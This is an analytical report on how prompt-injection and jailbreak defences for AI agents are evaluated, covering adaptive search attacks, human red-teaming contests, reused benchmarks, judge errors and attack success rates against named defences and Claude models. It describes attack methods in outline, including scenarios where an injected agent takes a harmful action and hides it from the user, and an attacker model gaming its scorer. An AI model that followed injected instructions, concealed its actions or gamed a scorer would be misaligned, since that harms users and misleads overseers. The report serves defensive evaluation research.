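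Retraining the model did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a static ASR of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search succeeded in 96% of the scenarios. With Spotlighting added, the static ASR was 1% and the search succeeded in 99%. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning reached an ASR of 100% against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Against Data Sentinel, the same attacker made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

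Some of the defences did make attacks harder. With PIGuard, the search failed in 29% of the Gemini scenarios, and where it succeeded, the median number of queries rose from 13 to 46. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting did not reduce performance on ordinary tasks, and it raised the median from 13 queries to 14. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defence.

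### People against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote injections by hand for 40 challenges and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. They beat every challenge, although the organisers didn't tell them which ones had a defence.

The automated search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios it shared with the contest, and the human entrants together succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the humans, because up to 500 people worked on a scenario that the search attempted in a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, one broke 75% and the other two broke fewer than the search did. The result is therefore good evidence that the search missed attacks that existed, but weaker evidence that a typical person attacks better than the search.

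The success rates per submission look much more reassuring. In one challenge against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. A developer could truthfully report that 99.6% of attacks by motivated people failed against MELON, even though somebody still succeeded. These rates also depend heavily on who took up each challenge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often against PromptGuard (23.8%) than with no defence (9.3%), and it's hard to see why the filter would have helped the attackers.

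Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", because a better attack may always exist. Failed attacks are still some evidence for a defence here, since the undefended models in the table serve as positive controls. The search broke every scenario on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, so PIGuard probably explains why 29% survived when it was added. On undefended GPT-5 Mini the search broke only 75%, so a scenario that survived there with a defence might also have survived without it.

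### Whether reacting matters, or only trying again

The search made up to 800 queries per scenario, while the static template had one attempt. The extra attempts may explain the whole gap, in which case adapting to the defence adds nothing.

To test this, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) wrote 21 scenarios for *Adaptive Adversaries*. In each, a defending model does an office task, such as reviewing expenses or summarising a meeting, while an attacking model controls part of what the defender reads or is asked. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw all the earlier replies, while the defender started afresh every round.

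In the first round, attacks succeeded in 3 of the 945 contests, all of them against Gemini. The total rose to 48 by the fifth round, 85 by the tenth and 108 by the fifteenth. The final attack success rate per contest was 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini. Since 23 of the successes came in the last five rounds, a longer test would probably have found more.

For three of the scenarios, the researchers then gave the attacker the same 15 attempts but hid its earlier attempts and the defender's replies. The attacker won none of 36 contests without this history, compared with 13 of 36 when it could see it. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference is still clear without them. The sample is small, and the true win rate without the history could be almost 10%, but this is the most direct evidence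 that adaptation helps attackers beyond the benefit of having more attempts.

The researchers also replayed 62 successful attack sequences unchanged. The sequences worked 67% of the time against the model they had originally beaten and 12% of the time on average against the other two models, though the rate varied widely. Sequences developed against GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 trials on Gemini and in 1 of 36 on Opus. As in Gray Swan's replays, the score depended heavily on which model the attacks came from.

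Adaptive testing can also show which weaknesses a fix has addressed. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 contests to 70. They fell from 13 of 45 to none in a scenario where the attacker invented an authority to get a paper accepted, but stayed at 18 of 45 in one where the defender had to protect an earlier user's password.

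### Jailbreaks against three Claude models

The experiments so far mostly concern prompt injection. In 2026 Franco, at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, made a similar comparison for jailbreaks, using 7,826 harmful requests and three of Anthropic's models. An attacking model without safety training wrote the attempts. A panel of five AI judges reviewed apparent successes, and Franco counted an attack as successful if at least four agreed.

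The static attacks disguised a request by encoding it, splitting it up or wrapping it in a template. In one-shot persuasion, the attacking model rewrote the request once to include a reason why the target should help. In tree search, it tried several rewordings, kept the promising ones and revised them in up to three steps.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
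| Static disguise | up to 0.2% | up to 0.2% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion and tree search combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

A developer who tested Opus 4.8 or Fable 5 only with the disguises would have reported almost complete resistance. The combined row covers the attacks that Franco ran in full on all three models. The newest model was the least robust to these attacks and its predecessor was the most robust, so a good result for one version does not reliably predict the result for the next.

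The study isolates the effect of adaptation less cleanly than the experiment with hidden history, though Franco reads it as a decisive win for adaptive attacks over static ones. One-shot persuasion doesn't react to the target, yet it did almost as well as tree search against Fable 5.1. More than half of the tree search's successes against each Fable model came at the first step, when it had little chance to learn from the target. Much of the gap between adaptive and static attacks may therefore come from their content, since known disguises no longer work on these models but a newly written, plausible reason sometimes does.

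The comparison between versions is also flawed because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer model than the one used on the other two, which may have raised Fable 5.1's score. Franco notes that a stronger attacker should have done better on every test, but Fable 5.1 was harder to break on child safety under tree search. Franco therefore stands by the direction of the difference but not its size.

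Fable 5 led partly because it answered fewer attacks. It gave a non-empty reply to 56% of them, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates against all three models (10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1), but persuasion still succeeded less often against Fable 5 (0.7%) than against Fable 5.1 (9.5%). Declining to answer does protect against misuse, but it can also lower a model's ASR without making the model any harder to mislead when it does answer.

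### A stronger attacker finds more

A developer who runs only one adaptive attack can overestimate a system's robustness, because adaptive attacks differ in strength as much as defences do. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, Opus won 53 of 315 as the attacker, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17, against the same defenders and with the same number of rounds. A test with GPT-5.4 as its only attacker would have measured an ASR of 5.4%, and one with only Opus would have measured 16.8%. Using all three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as using the best one alone, but took three times as many contests.

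*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that resistance fell for every defending model as attackers got stronger. The most robust defender, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget. Neither budget is a natural place to stop testing. In the same paper, an existing adaptive attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the paper's own optimiser broke 6 of 80 with only 25 queries to the defender.

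Other comparisons from 2026 found smaller gaps between static and adaptive attacks than Nasr and colleagues did. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the highest ASR that each defence allowed. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had looked strongest on the static test, allowed up to 50% under adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues achieved much higher rates against the same three defences, but they used different models and tasks, so stronger attacks may explain only part of the difference.

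Adaptive attacks can do worse than static ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defence, restored a meaningful success rate against most defences that had stopped the static attack. But it scored lower than the static attack against some weak defences, because its rules forbid reusing any of the injections it starts from. A real attacker can reuse an old attack that still works, so a test should include the static list as well as the adaptive attacker. It should also cover more than one set of tasks, since *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that worked on one benchmark often failed on others.

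An adaptive attack may also fail because it never starts learning. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence of that name, tested a published reinforcement-learning attack. Against most combinations of model and defence, every attempt scored zero, so the attack had no way to tell which attempts were closer to working. The paper says this isn't evidence of robustness, although in a results table it would have looked the same as a perfect defence.

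### Whether the attackers had it too easy

One objection to these experiments is that they assume too capable an attacker. *RAISED* treats adaptation as an extra capability and claims robustness only against attacks written without reference to its model. This claim is legitimate if readers see the restriction. It covers someone who plants the same injection on thousands of web pages, but not someone who opens an account with the product and practises first.

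*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) attributes the results of Nasr and colleagues, and of an earlier study in which Zhan and colleagues broke eight defences, to attackers who could see the model's gradients or learn a detector's threshold. This is only partly true of Nasr and colleagues' results. Their search received the filters' confidence scores, which a product would normally hide. But they used gradients against only one defence, RPO, and the contest entrants had neither gradients nor confidence scores. Knowing the design of a defence helped but was not essential. Against MELON on the model Llama-3.3-70B, the search had a 76% success rate with no knowledge of the defence and 95% once the researchers had described it.

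Attackers had other advantages that did help them. Contest entrants could read the agent's reasoning, and *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found that attacks work better when the attacker can see it. Jain and colleagues wiped the defender's memory between rounds. When they let it remember earlier rounds, successful attacks in three scenarios fell from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54, although the attacker's instructions still assumed that the defender had no memory of them. How much this advantage matters depends on the product. A chatbot may detect that a user keeps rephrasing a request, at least until the user opens a new conversation, but an agent that reads one email at a time may have no record of earlier ones.

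Another reply is that the experiments test academic defences one at a time, while companies use several together. Franco tested the Claude models without the output filters and monitoring that a product might have, and expects these would lower the success rates. The figures therefore don't contradict Anthropic's results for models with safeguards. However, Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters. They also broke Model Armor, a commercial product, in 90% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

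What a defence relies on may matter more than how many defences a system has. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations of a system that held secrets against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it, and no secret leaked in 15,000 attacks. Those attacks built on one another, so they are much weaker evidence than 15,000 independent trials. Checking replies also can't stop an agent from taking a harmful action before it replies.

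Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL because those designs would have blocked most of the attacks in their scenarios by default. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker would know the security policy and could attack whatever it depends on, for example by forging the labels that show where data came from or by persuading a user to approve a bad step. This would test such designs more fairly than more of the usual injections.

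### Errors in deciding what succeeded

The most serious objection is that adaptive attacks may be fooling the judge instead of the model. Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker who gets 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that this inflates the measured success of attacks with many trials. When they ran two popular judges on more than five million answers, the measured attack success rate differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models.

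In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human raters read 6,642 answers to jailbreak attempts that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and found only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced sample of these answers, four other judges did little better than chance on average. This was an unusually hard test, because one judge had already marked every answer as harmful and the answers came from fairly small open models. But a published ASR counts as successes only the answers that a judge marked as harmful, so these are the errors that matter for it. The attack with the most inflated success rate makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps whichever answer looks most harmful.

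This objection is much weaker for the prompt injections in AgentDojo, where software checks what the agent did, so the 96% success rate against MetaSecAlign is hard to dismiss. The objection applies more strongly to the 100% against Circuit Breakers, because the attacker's score depended partly on an automated classifier, and an attacker in training will learn to do whatever raises its score. Nasr and colleagues found that one attacker against StruQ raised its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defence.

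Automated checks can also miscount successes. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successes with their main rules and 152 with a broader rule that searched the whole output for protected text. In one scenario, the count rose from 0 of 45 to 24 of 45. Some of the extra cases were probably harmless, since the defender was repeating text that the attacker had supplied. But a rule meant to ignore refusals sometimes caused real leaks to be missed. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues for ICML, a machine learning conference, reported final success rates of 8.3% to 19.0%, slightly above the current figures.

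A scoring error can also make a defence look better than it is, and a stronger attack would not reveal the error. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) kept the attack, prompts, defence and judge the same and changed only which text the defence could read during scoring. Depending on that choice, the defence showed a statistically significant benefit in three of four comparisons or in none.

Small technical choices also add noise to the ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the automated attack that can take 256,000 queries, against one model with several reasonable settings for details such as the chat format and numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message. Small datasets add more uncertainty: if 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval is 42% to 58%.

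Beyer and colleagues also give reasons to tolerate some of this, since small tests are affordable and can still detect a large effect. A rise from 2% to 96% is far too large for differences in chat format to explain. Rankings of similar systems are much less reliable. In Franco's study, Fable 5 was the most robust model however many of the five judges had to agree, but the least robust was Opus 4.8 when the threshold was one or two judges and Fable 5.1 when it was three or more. To catch such problems, Beyer and colleagues recommend using several judges and having a person read about 100 of the answers for each new attack or defence.

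## Adaptive evaluation sets reused on new models

Most of the evidence on prompt injection in Anthropic's System Card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) comes from adaptive evaluation sets built against earlier models. Results for the same few models differ so much between sets that a reader's opinion of a model will depend heavily on which table they read.

### How Anthropic and Gray Swan made the sets

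The oldest set is the Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART), which Gray Swan developed with the UK government's AI Security Institute. In an online arena, thousands of people had attacked the models available at the time, refining their methods as they went. Gray Swan kept a selection of attacks that worked on several models. Testers run these attacks on a new model in 19 scenarios and estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 100 attempts. By June, Claude models had been close to the best possible score for several releases, so Anthropic stopped using ART as its main benchmark. It dropped ART altogether in July.

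ART's successor, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, has 28 scenarios in which an attacker uses an injected instruction to try to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files or send money. Its 1,130 attacks come from a later Gray Swan competition, and the organisers again chose ones that transferred well between models. ART tested only agents that call software tools, while the IPI benchmark also tests agents that write code or operate a computer through its graphical interface. Testers stop at 15 attempts instead of 100 because the new scenarios separate models after only a few attempts.

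To test Sonnet 5 as a coding agent, Anthropic used Shade, which Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models but not against Sonnet 5. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario. A similar test of computer use has 14 scenarios.

The browser test works like the later one for Fable 5.1, but with 129 web environments instead of 110. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks.

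### The same models in different orders

The table shows results from the System Card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July. All the models used extended thinking (writing out their reasoning before acting) and had no safeguards against injection. The IPI column gives the chance of a success within 15 attempts. The other columns give the ASR per attempt, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success.

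| Model | IPI benchmark | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |

Sonnet 5 did worst of the four models on the IPI benchmark but best in coding and in the browser. The results for Mythos 5 are more worrying. Anthropic announced at release that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, but nearly a third of the browser attacks succeeded against it. Someone choosing a browser agent by the IPI benchmark would have preferred Mythos 5 to Sonnet 5, even though the red-teamers' attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in about eight times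 as many scenarios.

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. If the 40 coding scenarios are a fair sample of coding work, 7 broken scenarios are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 33%, so the table can't show whether Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 is more robust there. Turning on the safeguards for Mythos 5 lowered its coding ASR per attempt from 0.45% to 0.41% but raised the number of broken scenarios from 8 to 11. The safeguards probably didn't cause that increase, because with about 35 successes in 8,000 attempts, a few will fall in different scenarios on each run.

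With safeguards on, no browser attack succeeded against either Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5. The Mythos 5 result is stronger evidence for the safeguards because the model was vulnerable enough without them to serve as a positive control. Without safeguards, attacks on it had succeeded about 383 times, in 71 scenarios. If the safeguards missed more than about 4% of such scenarios, zero successes would have been unlikely. The Sonnet 5 result adds little, because attacks on that model without safeguards had succeeded only 12 times, in 9 scenarios. By the same calculation, its zero is compatible with safeguards that miss up to 28% of such scenarios.

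Even the stronger of these results concerns attacks that nobody is known to have aimed at the safeguards Anthropic introduced with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic says the attacks in the September version of the browser set came from work against the older Opus 4.7. The 129 environments probably have the same origin. In September, one attack did get past the safeguards on Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

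### Successes in a few scenarios

Shade succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 0.31% of its attempts at the coding scenarios. If every attempt had that chance, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts at a scenario would be 1 − (1 − 0.0031)^200, or about 46%. Shade should then have broken 18 or 19 of the 40 scenarios, but it broke 7. A number this low would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests, so the successes must cluster. About 25 attempts succeeded, an average of three or four in each broken scenario and none in the other 33.

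Opus 5 is an extreme case. Its ASR of 0.54% in computer use comes from about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, attacks would have succeeded in about nine of the 14 scenarios. The average therefore greatly understates the chance of success for an attacker who finds the weak scenario. At 0.54% per attempt, the attacker would need about 130 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At the 7.5% that Shade achieved in the weak scenario, the attacker would need about nine, assuming that each attempt has about the same chance.

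The amount of clustering varies between models, so readers can't correct for it with a fixed factor. Sonnet 5's 12 browser failures fell in 9 scenarios, close to the 11 or 12 expected if attempts were independent. Mythos 5's failures on the same set did cluster: with ten independent attempts per scenario, an ASR of 29.7% would mean about 125 of the 129 scenarios were broken, but 58 were not. Readers can see this only if a developer publishes both the ASR per attempt and the number of broken scenarios, as Anthropic does. Publishing the number of successful attacks in each scenario would help more, because product owners want to know whether their own use resembles a weak scenario.

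The results also don't show that Sonnet 5 is safe in the 33 unbroken coding scenarios. After 200 failed attempts in a scenario, the true success rate there could still be as high as 1.5%, not much below the average for the seven that broke. Gray Swan later ran a stronger version of Shade on the same 40 scenarios and broke 36, including at least 29 that had held before.

### Saturation

A set is saturated when a model's score is so close to perfect that the set can't measure further improvement. ART and an earlier browser set both became saturated for Claude models. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that without safeguards, the attacks succeeded against the model in only 1 of 148 environments.

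Attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of the 129 environments in the later set. The two models may differ in robustness, but the later set was probably also harder. Sonnet 4.6 failed in 55% of environments in the earlier set, according to figures in *Prompt Injection Robustness*, and in 76% of those in the later one. A nearly perfect score on one browser set was a poor guide to how the next model in the family would do on another.

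The IPI benchmark is also already becoming too easy to measure further progress in Anthropic's models. In September, two months after it replaced ART, Fable 5.1 failed in 5 of 7,124 runs, and Anthropic estimated a 1.0% chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts. A successor that failed half as often would fail two or three times in a test of that size, and that difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. The benchmark can still measure substantial improvement in other companies' models. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%, and most scored between 24% and 53%.

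Anthropic deserves some credit for replacing sets on which its models looked almost perfect with ones on which they looked worse. However, this ends the record of results on the old sets. A saturated set can still show that a new model has become vulnerable to old attacks again, and readers can no longer check this for ART.

### Attacks chosen because they worked before

Gray Swan chose the attacks in ART and the IPI benchmark because they transferred between models, and this choice biases the scores in both directions. Transferable attacks are stronger than a random sample of the submissions, so they make a new model look less robust than the whole pool would. But as with any set built against older models, the scores can also make a new model look more robust than it is, because a weakness that its predecessors lacked will show up only if an old attack happens to exploit it.

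Selection also distorts comparisons between old and new models. Sonnet 4.6 was one of the targets in the competition that supplied the 1,130 attacks, and Gray Swan had also trained Shade against it, so some of those attacks fit Sonnet 4.6 especially well. Anthropic warns in notes to the results that the scores are not directly comparable for this reason, yet in the main text it calls the fall in the coding ASR from 12.71% for Sonnet 4.6 to 0.31% for Sonnet 5 a substantial improvement. Sonnet 5 may well be substantially more robust, but part of the fall must come from the attacker having practised on Sonnet 4.6 and not on Sonnet 5.

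By September Anthropic had stopped reporting IPI results for models that the competitions had targeted. This makes the remaining comparisons fairer, and it allowed Gray Swan to use attacks from more competitions, bringing the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. But all the models in the table still have an advantage, because no attacker had practised on them.

Results from the stronger version of Shade, with the same 40 scenarios and number of attempts, suggest how large such effects can be. All the models in the table below used extended thinking. The last column shows results with probes added, which are safeguards that check what the agent reads for injected instructions.

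| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |

Sonnet 5 gives the clearest comparison between the two attackers, because it answered every request itself in the test with the earlier attacker, whereas an older model answered many of the requests sent to the others. Its ASR per attempt rose about 65-fold with the stronger attacker. It was still the most robust of the four without probes, so its low score against the earlier attacker was not due only to the choice of attacks. But the size of that score did not indicate how often a better attacker would succeed. Opus 5,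 which had ranked second against the earlier attacker, ranked last against the stronger one.

The probes' benefit also depended on the attacks. Against the stronger attacker, they cut Opus 5's ASR by 80% but Sonnet 5's by only 19%. Perhaps the attacks subtle enough to fool Sonnet 5 are also the ones the probes tend to miss. Whatever the reason, the percentage reduction measured on one model shouldn't be applied to another model's ASR.

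### Training on similar attacks

A model can also do well on a reused set because its developer trained it on similar attacks, even if not on the set itself. Successful attacks from a competition or an automated attacker are useful training data, and later attacks from the same source tend to resemble them.

Anthropic says that its models never see the browser environments during training, but they could still be trained on the same kinds of injection in other environments. Several model developers, including Anthropic, helped build the IPI benchmark, and knowing what the scenarios look like could influence their work even if they keep the attacks out of training. None of this is evidence that Anthropic trained on the test attacks.

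Training on similar attacks is legitimate, and if attackers keep using those methods, users benefit from a model that has learned to resist them. A low score is still hard to interpret, however. The model could resist injections in general, it could resist only familiar ones, or the attacks could be poorly suited to it because they were built for older models. The results for Sonnet 5 against the two versions of Shade are compatible with a mixture of all three. Testers could separate these explanations by writing new kinds of attack that the developer hadn't trained on, and by letting an equally strong attacker practise on each model. The published coding results for the stronger Shade don't include Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so they don't show how much of each newer model's advantage over its predecessor remains against the stronger attacker.

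### Changes in the product

Even if the attacks and the model stay the same, the product around the model may change. ART tested only tool use. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 now has IPI scores within 15 attempts of 0.0% in tool use, 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in computer use, so testing only tool use would have missed nearly all of its failures. VentureBeat described a wider gap for Opus 4.6, which did badly with a graphical interface but withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. Browser agents also give attackers many actions to exploit, as Anthropic explained when it launched an earlier version of its Chrome extension, because they can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

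The model that answers can also change, which is less obvious. Since September, Anthropic's tests have included the classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, usually because they look like requests for help with hacking. In coding, Mythos 5 had an ASR of 0.45% in July, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with these classifiers, had 9.70% in September. Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests that got a valid response in the later test. Opus 5's score against the earlier Shade rose from 0.56% to 2.68% between the two tests, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of Opus 5's requests. None of Sonnet 5's requests went to an older model, and its score stayed at 0.3%, so the attacker had probably not become stronger.

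The same thing happened in the browser. When Fable 5.1 was tested without injection safeguards, Opus 4.8 answered in only 11% of attempts, but those attempts accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in roughly 17% of the attempts where Opus 4.8 answered, compared with about 0.9% of those where Fable 5.1 answered throughout. A safeguard against one kind of misuse had made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

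The stronger Shade had no success in the 2,826 coding requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but this doesn't show that Fable 5.1 alone would have resisted nearly everything, because the classifier decided which requests it answered. If the classifier passed the most dangerous ones to Opus 4.8, the requests left for Fable 5.1 were easier than average, and its clean record may not extend to the rest. The effect of passing requests on also depends on the evaluation set. On the IPI benchmark, it made almost no difference which model answered. One attack succeeded in 1,653 runs on Opus 4.8, and four succeeded in 5,471 runs on Fable 5.1.

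The browser set shrank from 129 environments to 110 between July and September, and results improved even for models that had not changed. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5's attack success rate fell from 0.93% to 0.28%, and Opus 5's fell from 3.70% to 2.09%. A reader who compared an old model's July figure with a new model's September figure would mistake part of this change for progress. Anthropic avoids this by rerunning the older models and reporting the new results together.

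Sometimes a reused evaluation set is run with the wrong model settings. Gray Swan discovered that its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the newer Claude models think, because a default in Anthropic's interface had changed. In computer use, Opus 5's score without thinking rose from 0.39% in July to 3.57% after the correction. The corrected test also passed some requests to Opus 4.8, so the correction may not explain the whole rise. The attacks were the same in both tests, so checking only the attack list would not have revealed the error.

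Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, so even the September figures describe a model it has since replaced. They are evidence about Fable 5.2 only to the extent that the new model and its classifiers behave like the old ones, and the differences between Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 give little reason to assume they do.

### The case that these tests are too harsh

Anthropic's main reply to high success rates is that its coding and computer-use tests give the attacker many attempts at a known target, which real attackers typically don't get. Anthropic also checked the successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1 by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios. It ran the browser test in its Cowork product, which always runs with probes, so no customer uses the configuration measured by the figures without safeguards.

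This is a good reason not to read 56.87% as the chance that a real-world injection will succeed. But allowing many attempts is more realistic than it looks, because a real attacker can spread attempts across thousands of users instead of repeating them on one. A real attacker can also open an account and practise on the product itself, whereas Shade had trained only on earlier models before the coding test. The test was harsher than reality in that Shade had more information about the scenarios than a real attacker would, but milder in that it had less information about the model.

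The reply also doesn't cover every set. In June and July Anthropic called its browser test adaptive and grouped it with the tests in which attackers refine their attacks. In September it stopped calling the test adaptive, explained that the attacks had been made against Opus 4.7, and applied the argument about harsh conditions only to coding and computer use. The September description is more accurate, because replaying an old attack ten times doesn't let the attacker refine it.

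Test conditions that favor the attacker make a low success rate stronger evidence of robustness only if the attacker is capable enough to exploit them. The earlier Shade had full knowledge of all 40 coding scenarios and 200 attempts at each, but broke only seven on Sonnet 5. The stronger Shade broke 36 of the same scenarios with the same number of attempts.

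## Competitions, bounties and expert teams

People who attack a live model can invent new methods and adapt their approach to the model's responses. Reused evaluation sets offer neither advantage because their attacks come from work on older models. But in a competition or a bounty (which pays for successful attacks), people focus on whatever earns a reward, and this affects the success rate the organisers measure.

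### A contest with 464 attackers

Gray Swan runs the Arena, a website where people compete for prizes by breaking AI models. In late 2025 it held a three-week prompt-injection contest with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the contest. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. The agent called software tools in 18 of the 41 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in 8.

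The attacker controlled one item the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a code file. To succeed, the attack had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user in its final reply. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once. The attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. The share of scenarios in which participants broke a model at least once was much higher. Not counting four pilot scenarios, it was 13 of 37 for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

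Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to a single injection, because participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates may also be too low, because more skilled or patient attackers might have done better. The concealment rule also excluded many harmful actions, though a user whose files were deleted may not care much whether the agent admits it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts led to the harmful action, and only about half of those also satisfied the judge of the final reply. On Opus 4.5, about a quarter of the attempts that led to the harmful action also satisfied the judge, so the agent took the harmful action at roughly four times its ASR.

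Comparisons between the models are more reliable than the absolute rates. Each participant saw the models under a different random set of false names, so nobody could single out a famous model or compare notes on a particular one. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and those with higher attack success rates did not attract noticeably more attackers. The organisers asked companies to turn off their external filters, so the results apply to the models and not the products.

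Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, which suggests participants were not running out of attacks. For several models, the rate rose between the 4,000th and the 9,000th attempt, perhaps because someone found a method that worked and reused it. If the contest had ended at 4,000 attempts per model, those models would have looked more robust.

One inventive participant can make a large difference to a contest's results. Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from the same person, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. The contest is therefore closer to a test by 50 people than by 464, and its 271,588 attempts are certainly not independent trials. The paper gives the ASR for tool-using agents as 4.82% (95% confidence interval 4.68%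 to 4.96%). An interval that narrow makes sense only if the attempts are independent, so a different group of participants could easily produce a rate well outside it.

The number of successes can also overstate the number of distinct weaknesses, because the organisers removed exact duplicates but counted reworded copies of an attack as new. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes how such counts can mislead developers. Researchers retrained a small model on successful attacks from two automated tools, which had found 7,132 and 4,282 respectively. In three of four tests, the version trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the tools repeating a few tricks in new words.

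### Which attacks carry over

When Gray Swan replayed these attacks, those that had beaten Opus 4.5 transferred far better than those that had beaten weaker models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit something fundamental about how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, whereas simpler tricks are enough for weak models. The evidence is limited, since only 44 of the replayed attacks had beaten Opus 4.5. Participants could also adapt a method that worked on one model to others during the contest, which would exaggerate the transfer.

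Because of the asymmetry, an attack that works on a competitor's model may also work on a developer's own, especially if the competitor's model is more robust. A developer that tests only its own model will miss these attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes contests as valuable partly because they provide this kind of information about what dedicated attackers can find once models resist the known static attacks.

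The replays also showed that a single result depends partly on chance, because many successful attacks failed when Gray Swan ran them again on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time. The contest judged each attack only once per model, so it probably also recorded some attacks as failures that would have worked on another try.

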